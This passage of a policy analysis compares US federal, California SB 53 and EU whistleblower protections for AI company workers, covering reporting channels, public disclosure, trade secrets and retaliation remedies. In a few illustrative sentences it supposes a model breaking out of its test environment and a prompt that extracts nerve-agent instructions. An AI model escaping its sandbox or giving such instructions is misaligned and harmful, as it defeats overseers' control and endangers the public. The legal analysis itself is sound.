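The U.S. Senate bill protects a worker who tells a supervisor, or anyone else "working for the employer" who she reasonably believes can investigate or fix the problem. SB 53 protects much the same reports, but only when they come from the risk staff it covers. Neither text mentions the board of directors. A paid director probably counts as working for the company, but a director of a separate parent organisation, such as the foundation that controls OpenAI, might not.

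This gap could have mattered to Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024. By his account, which Zvi summarised, he wrote a memo warning that spies could steal the company's models and research, and sent it to the board after a serious security incident. He says that human resources gave him an official warning for this, and that the company later told him the memo was why it was dismissing him instead of warning him again. OpenAI said it dismissed him for leaking information, and later told the New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. The federal bill's term "AI security vulnerability" covers a lapse that could let a foreign state steal a model. Under the bill, the two sides would have argued about OpenAI's motive and about whether its directors worked for it. Adding "any director" to the list of recipients would leave only the argument about motive.

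European law regulates reporting channels as well as retaliation. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, requires companies with 50 or more workers to set up a confidential channel for reports of breaches of EU law. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days, have an impartial person or department follow it up, and give the worker feedback within a further three months. A worker who only mentions a problem informally to her manager may not have used this channel, so she is safer if she also submits a written report through it.

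The Directive lets each member state decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports, but it protects anonymous reporters who are later identified. SB 53 is stricter and requires the largest developers to run an anonymous channel for their risk staff, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any director accused in a report. The federal bill doesn't require a channel. Luskin reads it as protecting reports made through existing compliance programmes, but many companies use outside firms to run their hotlines, and it is unclear whether the person who answers the phone counts as working for the employer.

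Anonymity also has practical limits. If only four people saw a test result, a report that quotes it must have come from one of them. Saunders gives the example of a hotline that reaches a single board member, who can identify the caller and conceal anything embarrassing. He would prefer the report to go simultaneously to every director, a regulator and a government body with technical expertise, so that no recipient could suppress it alone. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, recommend that the board govern the channel and that executives and company lawyers have no control over it.

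### Regulators and attorneys general

Outside the company, the federal bill protects reports to the US Attorney General, the appropriate regulatory official and any regulatory or law enforcement agency. SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general and federal authorities. It also lets the public report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but it does not list that office as a recipient of protected reports. An employee who wants to warn about a dangerous but legal situation should therefore go to the attorney general.

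The federal bill may leave out some of the officials who would best understand a technical warning. The federal centre that tests AI models before release belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops standards and does not regulate or police anyone. If an engineer took a worrying result to the centre's scientists, that might not count as telling a "regulatory or law enforcement agency". Congress could fix this by covering reports to any federal agency. Gitau and colleagues would also name state regulators and attorneys general, whom the bill doesn't mention.

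According to Mondaq, New York Attorney General Letitia James issued an alert inviting people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through her office's secure portal. She can already enforce the state's data-security law and seek civil remedies under the federal computer-crime statute. From January 2027 she will also be able to enforce the RAISE Act, which will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents promptly. Her power to act on a hazard that breaks no law is much more doubtful, even though the alert covers unsafe conduct.

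The portal doesn't protect anyone from retaliation, so workers in New York have to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law. To be protected when telling a public body, a worker must normally first make a good-faith effort to notify a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to correct the problem. The exceptions include cases where there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety, or where the worker reasonably believes that the employer would destroy evidence or that the supervisor already knows and won't act. A researcher who files through the portal without having told anyone at work would therefore normally need an exception to apply.

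The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is a portal that sends reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act against companies providing general-purpose models. Anyone with a professional connection to such a company can submit a report and supporting documents in any EU language. The sender can stay anonymous and still answer the Office's questions through a secure inbox. The deadline for feedback is three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

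An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool too, but would get little from it beyond confidentiality. According to AIWI, the EU's protections against retaliation apply to people whose contracts are governed by EU law. SB 53 doesn't list foreign authorities, and the American immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers disclosures only to federal, state and local officials in the United States. If the engineer's report contained trade secrets, sending it to EU authorities could be riskier than sending it to California authorities.

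Each of these offices needs to be able to evaluate the reports it receives. Ganz and Koch want agencies that take AI reports to have technical experts available. They also want deadlines for a response, because they think the main deterrent to potential whistleblowers is the belief that nothing will happen.

### Congress, outside experts and the press

The federal bill protects information given to any member or committee of Congress. A worker will probably speak to an aide. The bill doesn't mention staff, but a court would probably treat telling an aide as telling the member. The term "a federal authority" in SB 53 may or may not include a senator.

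Members of Congress can investigate, hold hearings and change the law, so it is useful to warn them about a danger that is still legal. But they are less bound to secrecy than other officials, so a secret that a worker gives them could become public. A federal employee who reveals a trade secret learned at work, without legal authority, can go to prison. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing and placed them on the public record. The Supreme Court held in 1972 that the Constitution shielded him from legal consequences for what he did at the hearing.

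None of the three laws treats a conversation with an outside expert as a protected report, although an engineer who isn't sure whether a result is dangerous may need to consult one. The Directive protects "facilitators", who help a worker report in confidence, but an outside scientist may not qualify. Aschenbrenner's case shows the risk of consulting outsiders. OpenAI complained of a leak after he shared a planning document with outside researchers for feedback. He says he had removed the confidential information first, and that the company objected to a line about planning for human-level AI in 2027 or 2028.

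Insiders can sometimes get expert advice without revealing confidential information. Gitau and colleagues describe Third Opinion, a service run by AIWI that lets insiders anonymously consult independent experts whom they help choose. This works for general questions, such as "is a model that does this dangerous?", but less well when the answer depends on confidential details.

Legislators could also designate expert organisations as protected recipients and bind them to confidentiality. Saunders suggests that such an organisation should be credible enough to announce, without giving details, that several people have raised concerns about a topic and that it thinks the company is behaving irresponsibly.

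Of the three, only the European Directive protects a worker who takes confidential information to the press, and then only under certain conditions.

| Recipient | Federal bill | SB 53, for risk staff | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes | Yes | Safest through the official channel |
| Board | Probably | Probably | Safest through the official channel |
| Anonymous company channel | Protects most reports but requires no channel | The largest developers must provide one | Confidential channel required; anonymity depends on the country |
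| Regulator or attorney general | Yes | California's attorney general and federal authorities | Designated national authorities and relevant EU bodies |
| Legislator | Any member or committee of Congress | Unclear | Unclear |
| Outside expert | No | No | No |
| Press or public | No | No | Under conditions |

### Going public under EU law

A worker who discloses a breach publicly keeps the Directive's protection in any of these situations:

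- She reported it to an authority, with or without telling her company first, and nobody took appropriate action within the deadline, which is normally three months.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or has little prospect of success, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or because the authority is involved in the breach.

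In every case the whistleblower must also have reasonable grounds to believe that revealing the information was necessary to expose the breach. For example, a tester in Paris who discovers that her employer faked a legally required safety evaluation could release the messages in which managers agreed to fake it, but she could not expect protection if she also published the model's training code. The Directive does not affect national rules on classified information, and member states must penalise people who knowingly disclose false information.

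The reference to irreversible damage fits the argument for specially protecting AI workers. If the Paris tester reasonably believes that tomorrow's launch could help people make biological weapons, she doesn't have to wait three months before going public. But she can't go public just because she fears how her manager would react to an internal complaint, since she can report directly to an authority instead.

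The Directive covers only breaches of EU law, so it won't protect someone who reveals reckless but legal conduct. But it defines a breach quite broadly, to include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule and breaches that are very likely to occur. The AI Act also requires companies that provide the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company that ignores a danger may well be breaking the law.

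Article 87 of the AI Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*) applies the Directive to breaches of the Act. eucrim reports that this protection began on 2 August 2026. Until then, workers who reported through the AI Office's tool had to rely mainly on its confidentiality, unless their report also concerned an area the Directive already covered, such as product safety or privacy. The Directive works through national law, and the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu cautions that some member states may apply it late.

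The EU amended the AI Act on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), just before the protection began. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments delay many duties for high-risk systems, ban more uses of AI, make it easier to process personal data to detect bias, and expand the AI Office's powers. Orrick's overview does not mention any change to Article 87, but anyone relying on that article should check the current consolidated text.

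The delays matter to whistleblowers even if Article 87 is unchanged. Someone who reports in early 2027 that a high-risk system fails the postponed requirements may have no breach to report, because those requirements won't apply yet. Researchers at frontier developers are in a better position, because the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that the AI Office and national authorities had begun enforcing the Act on 2 August.

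### Trade secrets and the American immunity

In the United States, a worker with a right to report may still face a lawsuit over the secrets in her report. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives her immunity from federal and state trade-secret claims if she reports confidentially to an official or a lawyer. She can also include the secret in a court filing under seal. If she sues her employer for retaliation, she can give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case, provided it stays out of the public record. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements, and they can't claim punitive damages or legal fees from a worker they didn't inform.

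Taking files in bulk is a risky way to use this immunity. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurer sued a manager who had taken boxes of documents from its office and given them to his lawyer. He claimed immunity, but a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the outset because it didn't yet know what the documents contained or whether he would use them only to report wrongdoing. It also ordered him to return them.

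For AI workers, the immunity's main weakness is that it covers only disclosures made solely to report or investigate a "suspected violation of law". Suppose an engineer tells a federal regulator that a model can break out of its test environment, and her explanation reveals how the company trains it. If no law forbids the test, the immunity may not apply. The federal AI bill might not protect her either, because it covers only a "lawful act" of providing information, and her employer could argue that disclosing a trade secret without immunity isn't lawful. The immunity also covers trade-secret claims but doesn't mention breach of contract, so the company might sue her over her non-disclosure agreement instead.

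Congress could solve both problems by adding a sentence to the AI bill stating that a protected report creates no liability under trade-secret law or any confidentiality agreement. Ganz and Koch recommend a similar immunity from civil and criminal liability. The European Directive already contains one, which covers reports to officials and public disclosures that meet the conditions. The immunity does not cover a separate crime, such as hacking, that a worker committed to get the information. The Directive also forbids authorities to use or disclose trade secrets beyond what they need to follow up the report.

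### Secrets that help a competitor and secrets that do not

Companies often call everything they haven't published confidential, though much of it would be of no use to a competitor. Saunders therefore reserves the term "trade secret" for information that another organisation could use to replicate a company's systems. This definition excludes details of a safety system that gives the company no competitive advantage, so he would let staff make those details public when they are relevant to a risk.

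He also describes how people could abuse such rules. An employee might post about her dislike of her manager on a day set aside for open discussion of safety. Another might put technical secrets unrelated to any risk in a whistleblower form, hoping they will leak. In both cases the information doesn't support a concern about risk, so a statute should require a connection between the information disclosed and such a concern.

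Saunders's definition of a trade secret is narrower than the legal one, which doesn't require that the information help anyone copy a product. A developer could therefore claim that even a failed safety test is a trade secret, because rivals could learn from it which methods to avoid. A statute that adopts his distinction should define it explicitly rather than use the existing legal term.

The distinction is also incomplete because it is based on harm to the company, not harm to the public. A prompt that makes a chatbot give instructions for a nerve agent wouldn't help anyone copy the chatbot, so it isn't a trade secret in his sense, but it still shouldn't be published. The cost of a training run may be commercially sensitive but harmless to everyone else. A drafter has to ask both whether the information would help a competitor and whether it would help someone cause harm. An email approving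 a launch despite a failed test would do neither, and it is often the best evidence of recklessness.

### The dispute over a public-disclosure right in the United States

In July 2026 AIWI published two conflicting recommendations. Ganz and Koch advised American legislators not to protect public disclosure. They acknowledged that international best practice protects it in cases of urgent or grave danger, or wrongdoing that nobody corrects, but noted that this would be unprecedented in the United States. That same month Gitau and colleagues, a group that includes both Ganz and Koch, proposed adding such a right to the federal bill. Their version would protect a worker who goes public in any one of three situations:

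1. She has reported through internal or external channels, and nobody took adequate action within a reasonable period.
2. She reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health.
3. She reasonably believes that reporting through those channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

The right would not cover classified information.

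Lack of precedent is a reason to expect a difficult vote, but it doesn't show that the right would be harmful. Federal employees can already go to the press about some dangers, which weakens even that reason. The two recommendations are compatible if the guide describes what a legislature is likely to accept and the proposal describes what its authors would like. A senator trying to pass the bill by unanimous consent could sensibly leave this clause out to avoid an objection.

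Gitau and colleagues' best argument is that without such a right, workers must choose between using official channels that may not work and losing all protection. They also suggest that public disclosure could be an alternative to burdensome regulation, since companies could innovate freely and insiders would warn the public if a risk appeared. This is less convincing because a warning achieves little if no official has the power to act on it.

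Their draft is looser than the European rule and needs tightening. Read literally, it would let a worker go public because she expected retaliation for reporting internally, even if a competent regulator was ready to hear from her. Many employees could reasonably expect retaliation, so the exception could cover most cases. Congress could require her to believe that every available official channel would fail. The draft also lacks the European requirement that the disclosure be necessary to reveal the problem, so it doesn't limit how much she can publish. Nobody can know in advance what a court will consider a "reasonable period", so a fixed deadline would be fairer to both sides.

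The fourth principle of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked companies not to punish public disclosure after other processes had failed. The best-known criticism of a right to go public came in response, from Joshua Achiam of OpenAI in June 2024. In a reply that Zvi reproduced, Achiam agreed that whistleblower protections must exist in some form but warned that revealing a frontier developer's confidential information "can be outright dangerous", however good the motive. He thought it would have been enough to ask for a right to discuss risk without revealing confidential material.

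Hostile states and rival companies would like to know how frontier models work and how well their developers guard them. Aschenbrenner wrote his memo to warn about weak security, but a public version with enough detail to be convincing could have helped the spies he was worried about. Criminals could use other details, such as the steps a model took to break out of its test environment.

Computer-security researchers commonly tell a company about a flaw in private and publish the details only after the company has had time to fix it. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally allows 90 days. A whistleblower could similarly announce that a hazard exists but hold back the steps needed to exploit it. This works less well if nobody knows how to fix the problem, which is often the case with AI models.

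Achiam's other main objection was that public disclosure would make people inside companies less candid. He believed that AI researchers had been free to discuss the dangers in public, with their leaders' support, as long as they kept confidential information to themselves. If safety staff threatened to break that trust, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had sought her out to discuss launches, knowing that she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that a company can welcome people who raise objections internally, but it is weaker evidence of how her colleagues would treat someone who might take their conversation to a newspaper.

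Jacob Hilton, who signed the letter, pointed out a limit to Achiam's alternative. A company can publish a thorough safety framework and then give its testers too little time to follow it. Outsiders can't see this, and a tester who describes it has to reveal confidential information. A right to discuss risk in general terms would not let her expose the broken commitment. She could still report it to an authority if one had the power and expertise to act, so Hilton's point is strongest where none does.

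Zvi, who also had doubts about the letter's principle, thought it highly reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist people who sound the alarm, even if companies could still dismiss them. As a compromise, a legislature could protect workers who go public under the right conditions from lawsuits, blacklisting and the loss of vested shares, without forcing companies to keep trusting them with secrets. Dismissed workers would still lose their salaries and perhaps their visas, so the compromise would help wealthy researchers most.

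### When many people can each decide to disclose

A right to disclose confidential information on one's own judgement becomes riskier as more people hold it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the "unilateralist's curse". If any member of a group can take an action alone, the person most inclined to take it decides for everyone, and that person has probably overestimated its benefits.

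Suppose a developer has 500 insiders, each with a 1% chance per year of making a mistaken public disclosure. If they judge independently, the chance of at least one mistaken disclosure in a year is about 99.3% (1 − 0.99^500), and the expected number is five. To bring that chance below 10%, each person's chance of error would have to fall to about one in 4,700.

Real colleagues don't judge independently, because they see the same evidence, talk to each other and can be misled by the same ambiguous result. The table shows how much this and other changes to the example matter. All the figures are invented.

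| Assumption | Chance of at least one mistaken disclosure |
|---|---|
| 500 people judge independently, each with a 1% chance of error | 99.3% |
| One year in ten is confusing, with a 9.1% chance of error per person, against 0.1% in other years | 45% |
| The staff form 20 teams, and each team judges as one person | 18% |
| All 500 judge as one person | 1% |
| Only five people know the secret, and they judge independently | 4.9% |
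| 500 people first consult an adviser who catches nine mistakes in ten | 39% |
| An official then catches nine in ten of the remaining mistakes | 4.9% |

The average person's chance of error is 1% in each of the first four rows, so the large differences between these rows come only from how errors are shared. Shared errors are rarer, but they look more convincing. In the confusing year, about 45 people would be ready to make the same mistake, and a journalist might take their agreement as proof. But agreement among colleagues who have all seen the same test result is weak evidence that they interpreted it correctly.

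The number of people who know a secret matters as much. The 99.3% figure holds only if all 500 insiders know something they could wrongly disclose. Companies usually restrict their most dangerous information to far fewer people, which reduces the risk of a wrongful disclosure but also leaves fewer people who could give a justified warning.

Requiring people to consult someone first greatly reduces mistakes in the example, which is a good argument for official channels and protected outside experts. But advisers and officials also turn away warnings that deserve publication. If each rejected 20% of these, only 64% would get through both. The benefit also shrinks if the official relies on the adviser's opinion, since both may then miss the same error. It is therefore better to require the worker to consult someone than to give that person a veto.

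The harm from a mistaken disclosure depends on what it contains. If an insider wrongly claims that her company skipped a safety test, the company can publish the result or let a regulator confirm that the test took place. Some people will never see the correction, and the company may have to reveal confidential records to prove its case, but most of the damage is temporary. Five false claims do roughly five times as much damage as one, so making errors less common limits the harm.

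Nobody can take back a published model or a working method for defeating its safeguards, so the first leak does nearly all the damage. For information like this, the relevant risk is the chance of at least one disclosure, and even the 4.9% in the table could be too high to accept.

A public-disclosure clause should therefore treat claims and dangerous secrets differently. It could protect a worker who publishes her conclusion and the evidence needed to support it, either in an emergency or after officials have failed to act. It should never protect publishing a model, its training methods or working instructions for misusing it, though she could still give these to an authority in confidence. She would sometimes have to make a serious accusation without her best proof, and the company would probably say she had none. An independent organisation of the kind Saunders proposes could then confirm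 that it had seen the evidence, without releasing it.

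## Proving retaliation and making good the loss

A worker who gives the right kind of warning to the right official can still lose her case, because she must also show that the warning contributed to her dismissal. Employers rarely put that reason in writing. For example, a researcher might tell a federal regulator in March that a safeguard doesn't work, and her company might dismiss her in May, citing poor performance.

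### A claim under the federal bill

The U.S. Senate bill would send her first to the Labor Department, under a procedure that Congress wrote for airline whistleblowers in 2000. That law gives her 90 days from the dismissal to file a complaint, which must contain facts that would suggest retaliation if nobody contradicted them. The department cannot investigate without those facts, according to a rule on airline cases from its workplace safety agency, OSHA (2003). The department must also drop the case if the employer proves at the outset that it would have dismissed her anyway. Investigators can fill gaps in the written complaint by interviewing her, according to a later rule from OSHA (2015) for other transport workers.

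The department has 60 days from receiving the complaint to hear the employer's side and investigate, under the procedure described in the Federal Register (2003). If it finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated, it issues a preliminary order to reinstate the employee. Either side can then ask for a full hearing, but the employer's objection doesn't suspend the order. An employer may still refuse to take the employee back, and in 2006 a federal appeals court declined to enforce such an order under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

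If the department has made no final decision after 180 days, and she hasn't delayed the case in bad faith, she can sue in federal court, where either side can have a jury. A contract that requires arbitration can't stop her. If she wins, the company must reinstate her with the seniority she would have had, give her twice her lost pay with interest, compensate her for other losses, and cover her legal costs.

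The bill's generous time limits apply only in court. A researcher has six years from the retaliation or three years from when she should have discovered the key facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. Gitau and colleagues read this as whichever of the first two periods ends later, which is probably right because the ten-year limit would otherwise never apply. But she must first complain to the department within 90 days, and missing that deadline could end her case years before the court deadline. Ganz and Koch recommend at least three years for retaliation claims. Congress would need to apply that period to the complaint to the department as well.

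The bill has a similar gap on the burden of proof. It applies the airline law's burdens to complaints before the department but doesn't say which burdens apply in court. Sarbanes-Oxley expressly applies the same burdens in both. Without such a provision, an employer could argue that the researcher must prove to a jury that she would have kept her job if she hadn't given the warning. The Supreme Court adopted that stricter test in 2013 for retaliation claims under the main federal law on employment discrimination, which, like the bill, uses the word "because".

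### Contributing factor and rebuttal

Under the airline law's test, she has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal, even if it wasn't the main reason. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that whistleblowers suing under Sarbanes-Oxley, which uses this test, don't have to prove that their employer intended to retaliate.

If she succeeds, the company has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her even if she had said nothing. Its account must be highly probable, a stricter standard than more likely than not. Suppose she had missed two deadlines and her manager was also annoyed about her call to the regulator. The company could still win if it had routinely dismissed people who missed two deadlines, but it would probably lose if it had forgiven everyone else.

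Many other employment cases follow a test that is easier for the employer. The company only has to offer a legitimate reason for its action, and the worker must then prove that the reason is a pretext. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers, notes that California whistleblowers no longer have to prove pretext, which puts more pressure on the company to prove its reason.

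### The January 2026 dismissal at OpenAI

Even with a favourable test, a worker needs evidence that her employer usually controls. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who was its vice president of product policy. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce sexual content and, according to Sayidali and colleagues, had raised concerns about child safety.

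OpenAI said it fired Beiermeister for sexual discrimination, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. TechSpot's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT adult mode fired* added that the decision was reportedly unrelated to any issue she had raised. Beiermeister told the Journal that the allegation was "absolutely false", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

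If the federal bill had been law, she would first have had to show that her objection concerned a specific danger, such as one to minors, and was more than a disagreement about a product. Then she would have had to connect it to her dismissal. The timing would have helped her, but it couldn't have ruled out that she was dismissed over a colleague's genuine complaint that happened to arrive in the same period.

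A court would need to know when the colleague complained, what the investigation found, whether the people who dismissed the employee were the ones she had opposed, and how OpenAI had treated others accused of similar conduct. OpenAI would hold most of this evidence and would have good reasons to keep a discrimination complaint confidential. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. They are right about outsiders, but the employee could demand the records in a lawsuit, and once she had shown that her objection contributed to her dismissal, OpenAI would bear the heavier burden of proof.

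It is also possible that a colleague made a genuine complaint and managers responded to it more harshly because of her objection. She could then satisfy the contributing-factor test, and the case would depend on whether OpenAI could show that it would have dismissed her anyway.

### Claims under SB 53

California's SB 53 uses the same two burdens of proof and applies them in court, so the employee doesn't need to go through an agency first. According to the text on FindLaw, she can also ask a judge for a temporary order while the case continues. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees into silence. An appeal doesn't suspend the order, but the company may still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

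This makes it unusually easy to get an order. When California adopted a similar standard for other retaliation cases in 2017, Fisher Phillips told employers in *Governor Brown Signs Bill to Significantly Alter California Retaliation Law* that it set a much lower burden than for any other kind of injunction.

SB 53 is less clear about money. It lets a court award legal fees to a successful employee and preserves her remedies under other laws, but it doesn't mention back pay or set a time limit. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that the law also lacks compensatory and punitive damages, and expects litigation over what employees can recover. But LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says California's existing remedies apply and a successful employee would be entitled to damages. LawAI is probably right about lost wages,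 since the state's Labor Code already provides for them when an employer punishes someone for using rights under the code. A new statute should still list its remedies, so an employee knows what she could recover before she decides to speak.

### California's 90-day presumption

California made causation easier to prove in 2023 with SB 497. If an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of certain protected activities, the law presumes that the employer retaliated, unless the employer produces evidence of another reason. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497* (2023) explains that a worker previously had to show some causal link at the start of her case. Now she only has to show that the employer knew about her activity and acted against her within the 90 days.

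An employer can rebut the presumption. In the committee's example, an employer that catches a worker stealing the day after she complains about unequal pay can still dismiss her, because it can easily prove the theft. Once the employer gives a legitimate reason, the worker has to show that it is a pretext, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Navigating California's New Rebuttable Presumption Law*.

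It is uncertain whether this presumption covers reports under SB 53. The statute containing the presumption, as reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), covers conduct described in Chapter 5 of one part of the Labor Code. That chapter contains the general whistleblower law and the protection for political activity, so the presumption could help a researcher whose employer dismisses her a month after she campaigns for mandatory audits. But SB 53's whistleblower rules are in a new Chapter 5.1, as LegiScan's *Legislative Research* shows. A safety tester who reports a catastrophic danger that involves no legal violation may therefore not get the presumption. She could argue that the presumption's statute also protects any right under the Labor Code, which includes Chapter 5.1.

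Gitau and colleagues want to add a 90-day presumption to the federal bill. It would matter more at a hearing or trial than during an investigation, because the Labor Department normally accepts a short gap between report and dismissal as enough to begin investigating. At a hearing or trial, the researcher dismissed in May would no longer have to persuade a judge or jury that her March report contributed to her dismissal. If Beiermeister's objection had qualified for protection, OpenAI would have had to produce evidence for its account, though that evidence might well have vindicated the company.

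Their draft presumes retaliation when an employer takes an action "prohibited under subsection (a)", but that subsection prohibits only retaliation. Read literally, the draft would require the worker to prove retaliation before the law presumed it. Congress should instead refer to any dismissal, demotion or other penalty. It should also state that an employer can overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence, if that is what it intends. Otherwise a court might accept any plausible explanation and shift the burden of proof back to the worker.

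An employer can also wait until day 91 to retaliate. From then on, the worker has to prove the connection herself, though she can still rely on the contributing-factor test.

### What counts as lost pay

Back pay is normally what the worker would have earned between her dismissal and her reinstatement or the judgment, minus what she earned elsewhere. The bill doubles it but doesn't say whether it includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. For an engineer who is out of work for exactly one year, the possible awards are:

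| Share of pay in equity | Cash pay for the year | Double back pay, cash only | Double back pay, equity included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | $312,000 | $624,000 | $1.11 million |
| 50% | $278,500 | $557,000 | $1.11 million |
| 57% | $239,500 | $479,000 | $1.11 million |

If half of her pay is equity and only cash counts, the doubled award just replaces what she lost that year. If 57% is equity, it replaces less than she lost. Gitau and colleagues warn of remedies that cover only 20% to 30% of the harm, which is less than these pay figures imply for a single year. Their estimate would make more sense if it included shares she would have earned in later years or a rise in the shares' value.

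Skilled researchers may also find new jobs quickly, which reduces the award. If a researcher starts an equally well-paid job after three months, double back pay comes to about $139,000 counting only cash pay, or $278,500 including equity. But she may have lost several years of unvested shares in a company whose value is rising fast.

The law on unvested equity is unsettled. Gitau and colleagues note that courts have sometimes awarded it as damages but have also called such losses speculative, and that in *Shah v. Skillz Inc.* a court held that stock options are not "wages". They think the bill probably already lets workers recover some unvested equity, but they want it to explicitly include "equity or equity-like compensation" in back pay. This would make it much easier for a potential whistleblower to estimate what she could recover.

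Congress would also have to choose a date for valuing the shares. If $278,500 of equity triples in value before judgment, doubling the later value gives about $1.67 million for the equity alone. It may be simpler to order the company to hand over the shares that would have vested, plus a cash sum if Congress wants to deter retaliation.

Vested shares should be treated separately from lost future pay. If a company cancels $2 million of vested shares, roughly what Daniel Kokotajlo stood to lose, the natural remedy is to give them back. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably allows that. But under their amendment, a worker might claim that the cancelled shares are equity "otherwise owed" to her and ask for double their value, $4 million. The bill should state that vested shares are restored in full but not doubled.

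Another idea is accelerated vesting, which would give a successful whistleblower her unvested shares early. If she had four years of equity left at $278,500 a year, those shares would be worth over $1.1 million. Accelerated vesting would remove much of the financial fear of speaking, but it would leave some employees better off after a successful retaliation claim than if they had kept their jobs.

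### Visas and orders during the case

A researcher on an H-1B visa who is fired may need help long before she wins her case. Her 60 days to find a new sponsor could run out before the Labor Department finishes its investigation, and she can't go to court for 180 days.

Gitau and colleagues propose counting it as retaliation when an employer withdraws or does not renew a worker's visa petition because she spoke. If she makes a credible showing, the Department of Homeland Security would have to let her stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint is pending. They borrow from the POWER Act, an earlier bill that would protect workers once they file a complaint rather than only after they win it.

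Ganz and Koch would instead require reasonable cause to believe that "the disclosed behaviour occurred" before granting temporary status. This could exclude a researcher who reasonably believed in the danger she reported but turned out to be wrong. Since the bill protects reasonable mistakes, the visa rule should depend on whether the employer probably retaliated, as it does in Gitau and colleagues' version. That rule would give some workers a reason to file weak complaints and prolong them, so the department needs power to end the temporary status once an investigator rejects the claim.

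Temporary court orders could solve the same problem for everyone. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to include them, following a California provision that lets the state's Labor Commissioner ask a court for one. They say the bill offers relief only after the worker wins, which overlooks the preliminary reinstatement orders in the airline procedure. But those orders come only after an investigation, and employers may contest them. SB 53 is a better model than the provision they cite because it lets employees ask a court for an order themselves.

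A judge could let the company put the researcher on paid leave instead of sending her straight back to a secret project. Her shares would keep vesting and her visa sponsorship would continue, while the company restricted her access to sensitive systems. This would cost a frontier developer little and would prevent most of the harm that money can't easily repair later.

### Fines and criminal liability

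Back pay is too small to deter a large AI company. Gitau and colleagues point out that a $600,000 payout hardly matters to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation, since it would be 0.01% of that amount. An insurer may also pay part of the payout. Mondaq advises company lawyers to review their companies' employment liability insurance because of SB 53.

California can also fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation of its whistleblower law, and since SB 497 the money has gone to the worker. LawAI calls this meagre compared with the penalties of up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's other rules. Gitau and colleagues would let the Labor Department fine an organisation up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue per violation, and an individual up to $10,000. For a company with annual revenue of $5 billion, that would be up to $50 million per violation.

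A maximum that high needs rules for setting smaller fines, which their draft lacks. For SB 497, California's legislators agreed on factors to consider, including the seriousness of the violation, the harm to the worker and the effect on her colleagues' willingness to speak. Ganz and Koch would ideally give civil penalties to the worker. That makes sense at $10,000, but a possible share of $50 million would attract claims that have little to do with safety, so large fines should go to the Treasury.

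Gitau and colleagues' draft would also make it a misdemeanour for a manager to retaliate wilfully, with up to a year in prison. The maximum would rise to five years if the manager used or threatened violence, or if the worker had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. Federal law already makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence, but that law doesn't cover a researcher who tells Congress about a danger that is legal.

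Supporters of prison terms for retaliation expect the threat to deter managers without many prosecutions, and it might, since managers would have to serve any sentence themselves. But the bill is mainly meant to protect reports of substantial and specific dangers, so the five-year maximum would apply to many ordinary cases. Managers who feared prosecution might refuse to testify in the worker's civil claim, and some would keep a careless engineer on a dangerous project rather than risk being accused of retaliation. Congress could start with company fines and reserve criminal penalties for violence, threats and the destruction of evidence.

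### The employers' objections

Business groups opposed California's presumption because they feared frivolous claims, Reyes-Velarde reported in *Reduce retaliation against workers*. They argued that courts already consider timing, and that a dismissal within 90 days of a complaint can be weak evidence of retaliation, for instance if the worker got a pay rise in between. The presumption also gives weak performers more reason to warn a regulator before their employer dismisses them.

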